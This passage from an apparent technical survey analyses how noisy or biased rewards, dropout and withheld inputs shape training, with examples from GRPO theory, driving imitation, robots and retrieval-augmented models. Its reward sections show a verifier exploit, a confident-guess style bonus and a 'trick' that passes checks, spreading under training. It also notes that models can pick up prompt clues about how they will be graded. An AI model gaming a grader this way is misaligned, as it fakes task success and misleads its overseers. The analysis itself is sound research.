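That 43% is also the accuracy below which guessing earns more reward on average than working a question out. If working it out gives the right answer a fraction q of the time and an ordinary wrong answer otherwise, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.7q, against 0.5 for guessing. After the flips, the averages are 0.32 + 0.42q and 0.50, which are still equal at q = 43%. Training therefore favors guessing on exactly the same questions as before.

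Noise can even make the bias worse. If the style bonus comes from a separate part of the reward and the trainers flip only the verdicts, the bonus stays at 0.3 while J falls to 0.42. The threshold rises to 71%, so training favors guessing on more questions than it did without noise.

### What the sign of J decides

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how J drives training over time. They analyze Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that scores each attempt relative to its group. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, σ the standard deviation of the reward and η the step size. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

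rate of change of p = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

J/σ is the average difference between the scores of right and wrong attempts after the method divides by the group's standard deviation. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, first because training can compare right and wrong attempts only if the policy produces both, and again because the same change in the weights moves a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1.

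Every factor after the minus sign is positive except J, so the sign of J sets the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, there is only random drift. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Their coding experiments followed the predicted directions but were too short to test the claim about the end point.

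The analysis assumes small training steps and averages over the random sampling of attempts in each group. It also requires that the starting model sometimes gets the question right, because if p = 1, the rate of change is zero however good the verifier is.

Two verifiers with the same J can also train a model at different speeds, because σ depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. Suppose J = 0.3 for both a strict verifier, which rejects 70% of right answers and all wrong ones, and a lenient verifier, which passes all right answers and 70% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 with the strict verifier and 0.44 with the lenient one, so the model at first learns about 2.3 times as fast with the strict one. Late in training, the model learns faster with the lenient verifier, with p falling in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t for the strict one, where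 t is training time. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the strict verifier did slightly better. They cite the late-training rates in support, but learning is faster with the lenient verifier at that stage, so the early difference in σ is a better explanation.

The most restrictive assumption is that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the trick from the table makes up 1% of wrong answers at the start. The verifier then passes 20.8% of wrong answers, J is 0.69, and the equation predicts success. But the trick passes more often than a right answer, so training makes it more common. As it replaces other wrong answers, the share of wrong answers that pass approaches 100% and J approaches −0.1. So a high J at the start does not guarantee that training will succeed. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for such exploitable errors the field's largest gap.

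An average can also hide where errors are concentrated. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with incomplete code tests whose J was well above zero. As the theory predicts, wrongly passed programs did not become more common. But nearly half of the reward they earned went to real bugs, which were concentrated on certain tasks.

### When a smaller reward changes the outcome

Shrinking every difference in reward by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged only if training maximizes nothing else. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting model, π_ref. A coefficient β sets the size of the charge. The best policy is then

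π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the formula by setting the slope of the objective to zero, which gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and then taking exponentials. The reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying the reward by 0.6 has the same effect as dividing β by 0.6.

Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 0.2. With the original verifier, the reward multiplies these odds by exp(0.7/0.2) = 33, and the policy is then right 89% of the time. With 20% of verdicts flipped, the multiplier is exp(0.42/0.2) = 8.2, and the policy is right 67% of the time. More training would not bring accuracy back to 89%, but lowering β to 0.12 would.

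The "rate, not fate" result applies only without a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with the penalty, random flips lower the accuracy at which training settles, even if J stays above zero. Rad and colleagues also find that the penalty replaces the all-or-nothing outcomes with a stable point in between. At that point, the policy is more accurate than the starting model if J is positive, equally accurate if J is zero, and less accurate if J is negative.

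With a penalty, reward noise can limit how far training exploits a bias. In the example, the style bonus multiplies the odds of a confident guess over an ordinary wrong answer by 4.5 without flips and by 2.5 with them. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.33 would have the same effect without the random errors, but both methods also make the policy learn less of what the verifier correctly rewards.

The same formula explains why a KL penalty helps preserve variety, since the penalty leaves some probability on every output the starting model could produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if β is small and the network can't represent the ideal policy exactly, training can still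 end with very few distinct right answers.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation complicates this. Multiplying every reward by 0.6 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.6, so the scores do not change. Random flips are different because each reward is still 0 or 1, and the standard deviation doesn't shrink along with J. El Mansouri and colleagues show that noise multiplies the gradient by the shrinkage in J and by the ratio of the old standard deviation to the new one.

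For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, flipping 20% of our verifier's verdicts multiplies the gradient by 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.6 from J alone. Turning 40% of passes into fails also gives J = 0.42, but it narrows the spread, so the gradient is multiplied by 0.72. Normalization therefore undoes part of the loss only in the second case. It can never undo all of it, because random errors always add some spread.

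Trainers who know the error rates can correct the reward. For the flipped verifier, they would score a pass as (1 − 0.32)/0.42 = 1.62 and a fail as −0.32/0.42 = −0.76, so that a right answer averages 1 and an ordinary wrong answer averages 0. Group normalization cancels this correction too, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value. But the correction doesn't remove the style bias. A confident guess now averages 0.43, so its lead over an ordinary wrong answer is still 43% of a right answer's lead.

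Another exception is when trainers combine several noisy scores nonlinearly, for instance by scoring each output with three reward models and keeping the lowest score. Suppose one answer gets 0.7 from all three, and another gets 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3. The second has the higher average, 0.77, but the first has the higher minimum. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes outputs on which the reward models disagree, which may include outputs that exploit a flaw in only one of them.

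It does not help with flaws that all the models share, and shared flaws are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Jena and colleagues' argument also still applies. Even if dropout makes the three scores random, the average of their minimum is a fixed function of the output, so one output still has the highest average.

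### What ending the reward can and cannot do

Suppose a small network with no inputs chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so the network learns to choose left. If the rewards swap or disappear after training stops, the network still chooses left, because its weights are frozen and the reward is not an input. Ending the reward does matter in three cases.

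In one case, the policy receives its reward as an input while it runs. If we give a network a memory and a record of its past rewards, and train it while the two levers occasionally swap reward rates, it can learn to switch levers after a run of failures with no further change to its weights. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each failure then divides the odds that the current lever is the better one by four. Starting from 99 to 1, four failures bring the odds down to about 0.4 to 1, so switching is more likely to earn a reward. If rewards then stop and the network receives only zeros, it treats each zero as a failure and keeps switching.

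This network receives the reward as a cue, as Vamplew and Foale's agents did, so withholding or corrupting the reward during training can change how much the network relies on it. The example also bears on the dispute over Turner's claim that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake, because a training method that only adjusts weights can still produce a policy that keeps track of reward. A language model may similarly use clues in its prompt about how a grader will mark its answer, and those clues are also inputs.

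Ending a reward can also change the policy if training continues on another signal. With a KL penalty and the same reward for every output, the best policy is the starting model, so further training gradually erases what the policy learned from the old reward. With no penalty and a reward of zero for every output, the policy does not change. A new reward that favors the right-hand lever will eventually change the policy, but slowly at first. Under Rad and colleagues' equation for an error-free reward, a policy that chooses left 99% of the time initially changes less than a hundredth as fast as one that chooses left 50% of the time.

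The remaining case is a change in how people judge success. Suppose the model could work out the correct answer to a question 30% of the time. The biased verifier gives 0.41 for working it out and 0.50 for a confident guess, so training favors the guess. If people later grade by the truth, the policy scores 0% instead of a possible 30%. Training caused this loss, but it shows up only when the grader changes. Grading the same answers by both standards would detect it, but removing an input would not.

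## Experiments with dropout inside networks

Researchers first used dropout on a network's hidden units, which lie between its input and output, rather than on a cue in the input. The belief that random removal cures co-adaptation comes from those experiments, so how far their results apply to hints, memories and other outside signals depends partly on what they measured.

### The algorithm

Training with dropout repeats four steps:

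1. For each training example, drop each hidden unit with probability p, often 0.5, and keep the rest.
2. Set the dropped units' outputs to zero and compute the network's answer.
3. Compute the gradient through the surviving units only, so the example changes no weight attached to a dropped unit.
4. Average the gradients over a small batch of examples, each with its own random choice of units (its "mask"), and update the weights.

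After training, all the units are present, so the network multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by 1 − p to keep the average total the same. Suppose two units contribute 1 and 4 to a sum. With p = 0.5, the sum during training is 0, 1, 4 or 5 with equal probability, averaging 2.5. With both units present and the weights halved, it is always 2.5. Dividing the surviving outputs by 1 − p during training, as in the earlier penalty calculation, makes it unnecessary to scale the weights afterward.

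The match is exact for sums but not for the nonlinear functions a network applies to them. If the next unit outputs only the excess over 3, its average output in training is 0.75, but with halved weights it outputs 0. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) tested whether this matters in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*. For each of seven tasks, they built 50 networks with 20 hidden units and averaged each network's predictions over all 2²⁰ masks, about a million. The error rate of the averaged predictions did not differ significantly from that of the single network with scaled weights on any task.

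### Lower error rates and pictures of features

The table lists results from *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* and from the longer paper that followed it, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014). Several of the results were records at the time.

| Task | Paper | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2012 | 1.60% | 1.30%, or 1.10% with 20% of pixels also dropped |
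| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 2012 | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2012 | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 2012 | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| News topics (Reuters) | 2012 | 31.05% | 29.62% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2014 | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2014 | 43.48% | 37.20% |

The digits row overstates dropout's share of the gain, because the dropout networks also had a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested the cap with and without dropout on a single network design, and the error was 1.35% with the cap alone and 1.05% with both. They also found that dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 training digits, and that its benefit rose and then shrank as the training data grew. This pattern is consistent with dropout reducing overfitting, but it doesn't show whether dropout works by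 breaking up co-adaptation.

To show that dropout reduces co-adaptation, both papers rely on pictures of what first-layer units respond to. Hinton and colleagues found that units trained with dropout responded to patterns that looked like pen strokes, while the patterns for units trained without it were hard to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues made the same comparison in networks with 256 hidden units trained to reproduce their input image. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations and that this is probably the main reason for its lower error rates.

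The pictures are weak evidence for this. Neither comparison tested whether the other units still worked when one was removed. The two image-reproducing networks also had similar errors on test images, despite their different features. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, a different type of network, Srivastava and colleagues saw sharp strokes without dropout and coarser features with it.

A later experiment did remove units, and it distinguishes what a unit responds to from how much the network depends on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applied 50% dropout to one layer of an image classifier. Removing any single unit then reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class much less. But far fewer units in that layer responded to a recognizable concept, and overall accuracy was 2% lower.

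### Two rival explanations

One rival explanation is that dropout works by averaging many networks, since each mask selects a different one. Another is that it works as a penalty on weights. In a simple case, these and the co-adaptation account describe the same arithmetic. Let hidden unit i contribute aᵢ to a linear output, and divide the surviving contributions by 1 − p. For a given example, the squared error averaged over all masks is

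average error = (target − Σaᵢ)² + (p/(1 − p))·Σaᵢ²

The first term is the error of the averaged network. The second is the variance between masks, which acts as a penalty.

Suppose the target is 1 and p = 0.5. Two units that contribute 10 and −9 give the right total only because their errors cancel, and their penalty is 100 + 81 = 181. Two units that contribute 0.5 each also give the right total, with a penalty of 0.5. In this example the penalty is the pressure against co-adaptation, so it makes little sense to ask which one explains dropout's success. The two explanations differ only in more complicated models.

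Warde-Farley and colleagues tested whether dropout helps because it averages many networks. They trained 360 networks on digits, each with one fixed mask and its own weights. Averaging all 360 gave an error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout, so averaging separately trained networks did not reproduce the benefit. However, 360 is a tiny fraction of the possible masks, and the researchers had tuned the training settings for dropout.

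In a second test, Warde-Farley and colleagues kept dropout's random masks but changed the training goal. Ordinary dropout trains the surviving units to give the right answer by themselves. The new goal trained them to improve the combined answer of all the masked networks. This did no better, on average, than training without dropout, so the noise alone is not enough. The result fits the co-adaptation account fairly well, because under the new goal a unit can still depend on units that the current mask removes. They left open how much of dropout's benefit comes from averaging and how much from units that work well in many combinations.

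As for the penalty account, Wager and colleagues showed that in logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden units, dropout's penalty adapts to the data. To a close approximation, it is proportional to

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)·xᵢⱼ²·βⱼ²

summed over examples i and features j, where qᵢ is the predicted probability and βⱼ is the feature's weight. A feature adds nothing to the penalty on examples where it is zero, and little where the prediction is confident. Dropout therefore tolerates large weights on rare but informative features. In a simulation with 50 such features, 1,000 irrelevant ones and 75 training examples, dropout scored 73% on cases where a rare feature was active, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

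Dropout can thus improve accuracy in a model with no hidden units to co-adapt. Wager and colleagues note that, among rare features, dropout favors those "positively co-adapted with other features", because these combine to produce confident predictions.

The penalty account fits deeper networks poorly. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and every weight equal to 1. For inputs of 1 and −1 and a target of 8, the full network outputs 0 and has a squared error of 64. With 50% dropout, the average error falls to 54, because a mask that removes the second input sometimes produces the right answer. The "penalty" is therefore −10, and it depends on the target, unlike the penalty described by Wager and colleagues. Helmbold and Long also prove that dropout can produce negative weights even when the task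 is just to add up the inputs, which they say is arguably a form of co-adaptation.

### Measuring co-adaptation directly

The most direct recent measurement comes from Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*. They define a layer's vulnerability as the number of neurons that a typical piece of information about the answer depends on:

vulnerability = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; Y | all other neurons) / I(X; Y)

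Here I(X; Y) is the information that the whole layer X carries about the answer Y. Each term in the sum is the part of that information lost when neuron j is removed. If three neurons are copies of one another, vulnerability is 0. If the answer is whether an odd number of the three are on, each neuron is indispensable and vulnerability is 3. The second case is close to Hinton and colleagues' idea of a detector that helps only when specific others are present.

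Researchers trained digit classifiers with three layers of five neurons, silencing one random neuron in a chosen layer at each training step. Vulnerability in that layer fell roughly a hundredfold. Removing one of its neurons after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks. Dropout therefore reduces dependence between units, at least for the kind of removal used in training. But the intact networks' accuracy hardly changed, staying at about 95.5%, so reducing co-adaptation did not improve generalization here.

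A network could pass this test by storing copies of the same information. Srivastava and colleagues thought this unlikely because simply repeating a message is an inefficient way to protect it from noise. The 2025 measurements tend to support this view. The number of single neurons that could supply a typical piece of information rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. This suggests that the layers mostly protected information by spreading it over combinations of neurons.

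Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argue that a network with spare capacity would make just enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. They trained networks on digits with dropout rates of 10% to 30%, then removed more and more units. Networks that had memorized random labels withstood removal up to about the dropout rate used in training, and deteriorated soon beyond it. Networks trained on true labels withstood the removal of many more units, and their dropout rate made little difference.

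Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, measured how well networks tolerate missing units by varying dropout separately in training and testing. Networks trained on true labels with 10% dropout still benefited from more training data when up to about 60% of their units were missing in the test. With 70% missing, networks needed at least about 25% dropout in training, or more training data made their test loss worse. Above about 70% dropout in training, the networks could not learn effectively.

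Co-adaptation can also mean that units learn the same mistakes. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) study a network with two hidden units that learns from noisy labels. Each unit's weights have a part that matches the true rule and a part that is noise. If the noise parts have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging the units multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2, which leaves it unchanged when the noise is identical and halves it when the noise is uncorrelated. Without dropout, both units train on every example and pick up similar noise. With a 32% dropout rate, they often train alone, and the correlation drops. Each unit then matches the true rule less closely, but the network performs better.

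In this theory, the best dropout rate rises with label noise and is close to zero when the labels are clean. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) extends the theory to dropout rates that change during training. Mori and Mignacco also find that, in some settings, too much dropout stops units from specializing, so every unit keeps responding to the same mixture of features.

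Spreading information across units also uses capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many distinct features a small network represents and finds that dropout reduces the number by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. The paper proposes, but does not directly test, that each feature occupies more neurons, leaving no room for less essential features. If so, dropout inside a network with a reliable cue might displace weaker evidence instead of protecting it.

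### Why dropout can make reinforcement learning collapse

In reinforcement learning, dropout can cause a failure that looks like dependence on a missing signal but has another cause. In *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) studied A2C and PPO, two standard training methods that record a policy's actions and then adjust the probabilities of those actions according to reward. With ordinary dropout, the policy acts under one mask, and the update calculates the probability of the same action under a new one.

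Suppose an action has a probability of 0.5 under the first mask but 0.001 under the second. A2C follows the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, which contains a factor of 1 divided by that probability. The second mask raises this factor from 2 to 1,000, so one update can ruin the policy. PPO limits each change by comparing the action's new probability with its old one. But if a good action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 only because the mask changed, PPO may stop learning from it, as if training had already reinforced it.

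Hausknecht and Wagener's remedy is to save each mask and reuse it in the update. The table gives scores for simulated robots and one video game, relative to training without dropout.

| Task and dropout rate | A2C, new masks | A2C, saved masks | PPO, new masks | PPO, saved masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, 10% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Half-Cheetah, 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Hopper, 50% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
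| Breakout, 50% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Saved masks rescued A2C in all four cases and helped PPO on the robots, though PPO did worse with them on Breakout at this rate. The remedy works because the mask m can be treated as part of the action. The joint probability of mask and action is p(m)·π(a | s, m), where s is the situation. Since p(m) does not depend on the weights, the correct gradient is that of log π(a | s, m), computed with the mask used when the policy acted. Xie and colleagues had already stored and reused masks in 2018, keeping one mask for a whole episode so that the agent would explore consistently.

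With dropout inside the network, the policy receives the same observation when it acts and when it learns, and no information about the task is missing. The update goes wrong because it evaluates an action under a different policy from the one that chose it. Saving the dropout masks fixes this without changing the dropout rate or giving the policy new information. It would not help a policy that had never learned to work without a cue.

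However, the two problems could occur together. If trainers withhold a hint at random, they need to record whether it was present when the model answered. Otherwise, during the update, they may score a hinted answer as though the model had written it without the hint. A large drop in performance could then come from this mismatch rather than from reliance on the hint.

### From hidden units to an outside cue

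Hidden-unit dropout makes a network rely less on any one unit, but all of its units can still carry the same cue, as in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment. The dropout penalty is small when many units share the cue. If k units each contribute 1/k of the output, the penalty is p/(1 − p) divided by k, which is 0.01 for 100 units and 50% dropout.

In the earlier thermometer example, suppose 100 linear hidden units each receive both the exact figure in the file and the thermometer reading. Under 50% dropout, the best solution spreads the file's figure equally across the units, with a total weight of 0.99 on the file and exactly 0 on the thermometer. A higher dropout rate would shrink the file's weight but leave the thermometer's at 0, because mixing in the less accurate reading would only add error. Losing half the units would cause a modest error, but without the file the network would do no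 better than a constant guess.

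## Experiments that withhold or corrupt one input: driving, robots and retrieved documents

Dropping hidden units leaves a cue in place, so trainers who want a policy to depend less on one input have to change that input. Driving researchers did this early on in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations. The policy often receives a record of its own recent motion, which is an excellent cue to the expert's next action in the demonstrations because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment before.

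### The copycat problem

Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 100 time steps and then driving for 100. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver on every step except the one when the light turns green. But once the policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action, so it brakes forever. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the input reveals the last one. Two consecutive camera frames can reveal it, because the difference between them shows whether the car was moving.

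When the policy drives, the cue is still present but now comes from the policy's own past actions, so each mistake becomes part of the cue for the next decision. Testing on held-out demonstrations can't reveal this problem, because the past actions in them still come from the expert.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained networks to imitate experts at driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. One policy received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The comparison policy received random noise instead or, in the games, the screen without the number. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations not used in training. With more demonstrations, the comparison policy approached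 the expert's score. The policy with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the comparison policy but scored lower.

They also reproduce earlier results from a realistic driving simulation, in which one policy saw the car's past positions and the other did not:

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
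|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Wen and colleagues tested for copying more directly, by measuring how well a policy's last nine actions predict its next one. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. In the Hopper task, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of that for the expert. In Half-Cheetah, some imitators never started to move.

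### Withholding past motion

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network for Waymo on about 60 days of real driving. Its input was a map seen from above, including a trail of the car's positions over the last eight seconds. The researchers worried that the network would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down. They therefore erased all of the trail except the current position in 50% of the training examples.

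The final network behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenarios with stop signs and 20 without, so it was probably responding to the signs. But every version had trained with past-motion dropout, so the experiments can't show how much the dropout contributed. The dropout was not enough by itself. The simplest version, trained with only imitation and past-motion dropout, hit a parked car in about half of the test scenarios and never recovered when it started out of position in its lane. Only versions also trained on artificially disturbed trajectories recovered.

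Bansal and colleagues also withheld part of the training signal by switching off the imitation loss on a random half of the examples in their final version. In another version, they kept the loss on every example but gave it half weight. The two methods have the same average loss, so in theory they should favor the same solution. Random switching did better with parked cars, and half weight did better behind slow cars, but with only 20 scenarios of each kind, there is little reason to prefer either method.

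De Haan and colleagues masked each input variable with probability one half during training and told the policy which ones were missing. When tested with every input present, this policy beat one trained without masking in MountainCar and Hopper, but in only one of the three Atari games. It may have learned to act without the previous action only when that input was missing, as in the theory of cue dropout, and kept copying it whenever it was present.

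Their own remedy supports this explanation. It uses the same kind of masked training, then runs the policy with different inputs masked and keeps the mask that earns the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this came close to the comparison policy's score after tens of episodes, and it matched that score in two of the Atari games. The network had therefore learned a usable policy that didn't need the cue, but it used that policy only when the cue was removed.

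Withholding an input can also remove information that the policy needs. Wen and colleagues hid the velocities of their simulated robots, so a policy needed two successive observations to tell how fast its robot was moving. Those observations also revealed the previous action. The table gives average rewards; higher is better.

| Task | Current observation only | Two observations | Two, with dropout on the past one | Wen and colleagues' method |
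|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 |
| Half-Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 |

Dropout lowered the reward in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that dropout suits cases where the misleading cue is a single number, whereas in these tasks the cue was spread over many inputs. Losing velocity information probably lowered the reward too.

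Their own method is meant to remove only the harmful part of the cue. A second network predicts the previous action from the policy's internal features, and training changes the features to make that prediction less accurate. Erasing everything about the previous action would also erase much about the next one, because the two are similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the features lose only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

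With this part of the method alone, the Hopper policy's error in predicting the expert's actions was about ten times the ordinary policy's, but it scored 683 points compared with the ordinary policy's 293. The full method scored 1,086, still well below the expert's 1,780, and the gains did not clearly carry over to camera images.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that doesn't need the second network. Trainers choose the system's starting state, and the method uses this control to work out which inputs to mask. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks an input that influenced the expert. The demonstrations are limited to two small tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with a robot arm.

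### Missing and faulty sensors

A robot may lose any of its sensors, so trainers may not know in advance which input to withhold. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, trained agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. For an agent with *n* sensors, they masked between 0 and *n* − 1 at each training step, with every number equally likely, so at least one sensor always remained. With three cameras, this masks one on average. Across six tasks, masking slowed early learning, but final scores were similar to those of ordinary training or slightly higher.

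Masking prepares the agent for a missing sensor, but a camera blinded by glare still sends an image. The researchers therefore added a step that masks wrong inputs. The agent measures each sensor's "surprise", meaning how far its reading moves the agent's estimate of the situation from the world model's prediction. It then masks sensors in order of surprise and uses the combination with the lowest total surprise.

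The controls were an ordinary agent, one trained on images with random noise, and one trained with masking but unable to choose which sensors to mask. In a driving simulator with up to five faulty sensors, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The masking-only agent was steadier, but glare and delayed images still hurt its performance. The full method generally scored highest. At least one sensor always worked in these tests. The agent might also fail to reject a faulty sensor whose readings looked plausible, because they would cause too little surprise.

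Withholding every input at once is riskier. In *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025) replaced the whole observation with a learned blank input on 10% of policy updates. They wanted the policy to learn default actions, so that they could later exaggerate the difference between those defaults and its response to a real observation. The method helped in two simple tasks with a few discrete actions, but on six simulated robots it gave little or no benefit and sometimes did harm.

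One possible cause is the mismatch described earlier for random dropout masks, since some updates scored actions without the observation the policy had used to choose them. Blanking the whole observation also leaves the policy no other evidence to learn from.

### Training a robot to use feedback

Corrupting a cue can also teach a policy to rely on it more. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms with an unknown offset, or drift, added to every command. A separate reasoning model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and sent text such as "push right, slightly" to the robot's policy.

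Adding text feedback to the policy's prompt at first made it perform worse. Its success rate fell from 9% to 0% with a constant drift and from 42% to 16% with a random one. The policy's planned movement changed in the same way whether the text described one drift or its opposite. With no drift, even a 38-word note with no useful content cut the success rate from 96% to 51%, so unfamiliar text alone can cause a large drop.

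The researchers then collected episodes in which the robot carried out its planned movement minus the estimated drift, and trained the policy to produce the corrected movement. But the robot's situation also contained clues to the right correction, so the policy could learn these examples without using the feedback. To prevent this, they replaced the feedback on 50% of examples with a description of a different drift and changed the target movement to match. On another 10%, they replaced the feedback with a statement that there was none and used the original plan as the target.

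A two-weight model shows why this works. Let f be the correction in the feedback and x the correction suggested by the situation, each with variance 1. In the original examples, both equal the target, so any weights that add up to 1 give zero error. Now suppose that on a share q of examples, f still equals the target but x is unrelated to it. The error is

(1 − q)(1 − w_f − w_x)² + q[(1 − w_f)² + w_x²]

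For any q above zero, only w_f = 1 and w_x = 0 give zero error, so the policy has to use the feedback.

Zhang and colleagues added one ingredient at a time, using the same training episodes throughout:

| Training | Success, constant drift | Success, random drift |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected movements, no feedback text | 0% | 22% |
| With feedback, read only by the part that plans movements | 22% | 53% |
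| Plus markers separating feedback from the instruction | 47% | 56% |
| Plus counterfactual feedback | 82% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 45 episodes on tasks not used in the feedback training. The gain from 47% to 82% is 16 more successes, too many to attribute to chance. In a separate test, the policy received feedback before its first movement. The fully trained policy moved in almost exactly the direction the feedback described, and it moved the other way when the feedback was reversed.

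The researchers changed both the feedback and the target, so the policy learned to follow whatever the text described rather than evaluate it independently. Changing the feedback but keeping the original target would have taught the policy to discount the feedback. The robot therefore depends on the reasoning model being right. Across ten reasoning models, success under drift had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of the models' estimates. When there was no drift, success fell from 96% to 89%, partly because of false alarms.

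### Missing and distracting documents

Language models often answer questions using documents from a search system, but these cues may be irrelevant or lack the answer. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. The correct answer was the target in both cases, so the models had to learn when to ignore a passage. About 1,000 examples were enough to make them robust to irrelevant passages while they still performed well with relevant ones. The researchers also tried filtering out passages that did not support the answer, but the filter discarded useful passages too.

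*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) puts several distracting documents in its training examples and withholds the document with the answer from a chosen share of those examples. Keeping that document in 40%, 60% or 100% of examples worked best, depending on the question set, so withholding it helped on some sets and not on others.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the RAFT model scored 35.3%. A model fine-tuned on the same subject without documents scored 4.4% when given documents in the test. This comparison overstates the effect of the corrupted examples, because RAFT also trains the model to write out its reasoning. Without the reasoning training, RAFT scored 25.6%.

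The choice of irrelevant passages for training also matters. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage distracts a model from the right answer. Fine-tuning on highly distracting passages raised accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary search results. Random passages may be so easy to dismiss that a model learns little from them about checking plausible ones.

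### Self-correction without the answer key

Feedback can raise a model's score even if the model has learned nothing about judging its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers to a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 solved 75.9% of the problems at first, and 84.3% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising. Without that information, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%.

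The answer key helps by protecting right answers from revision. If a model starts with accuracy a, repairs a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones, its new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

With the answer key, the model spoils no right answers (b is zero), so GPT-3.5's gain implies that it repaired about 35% of its wrong ones. At that repair rate, spoiling one right answer in nine would cancel the gain. The models had not trained with this feedback, so their lower scores without the key reflect missing information, not co-adaptation.

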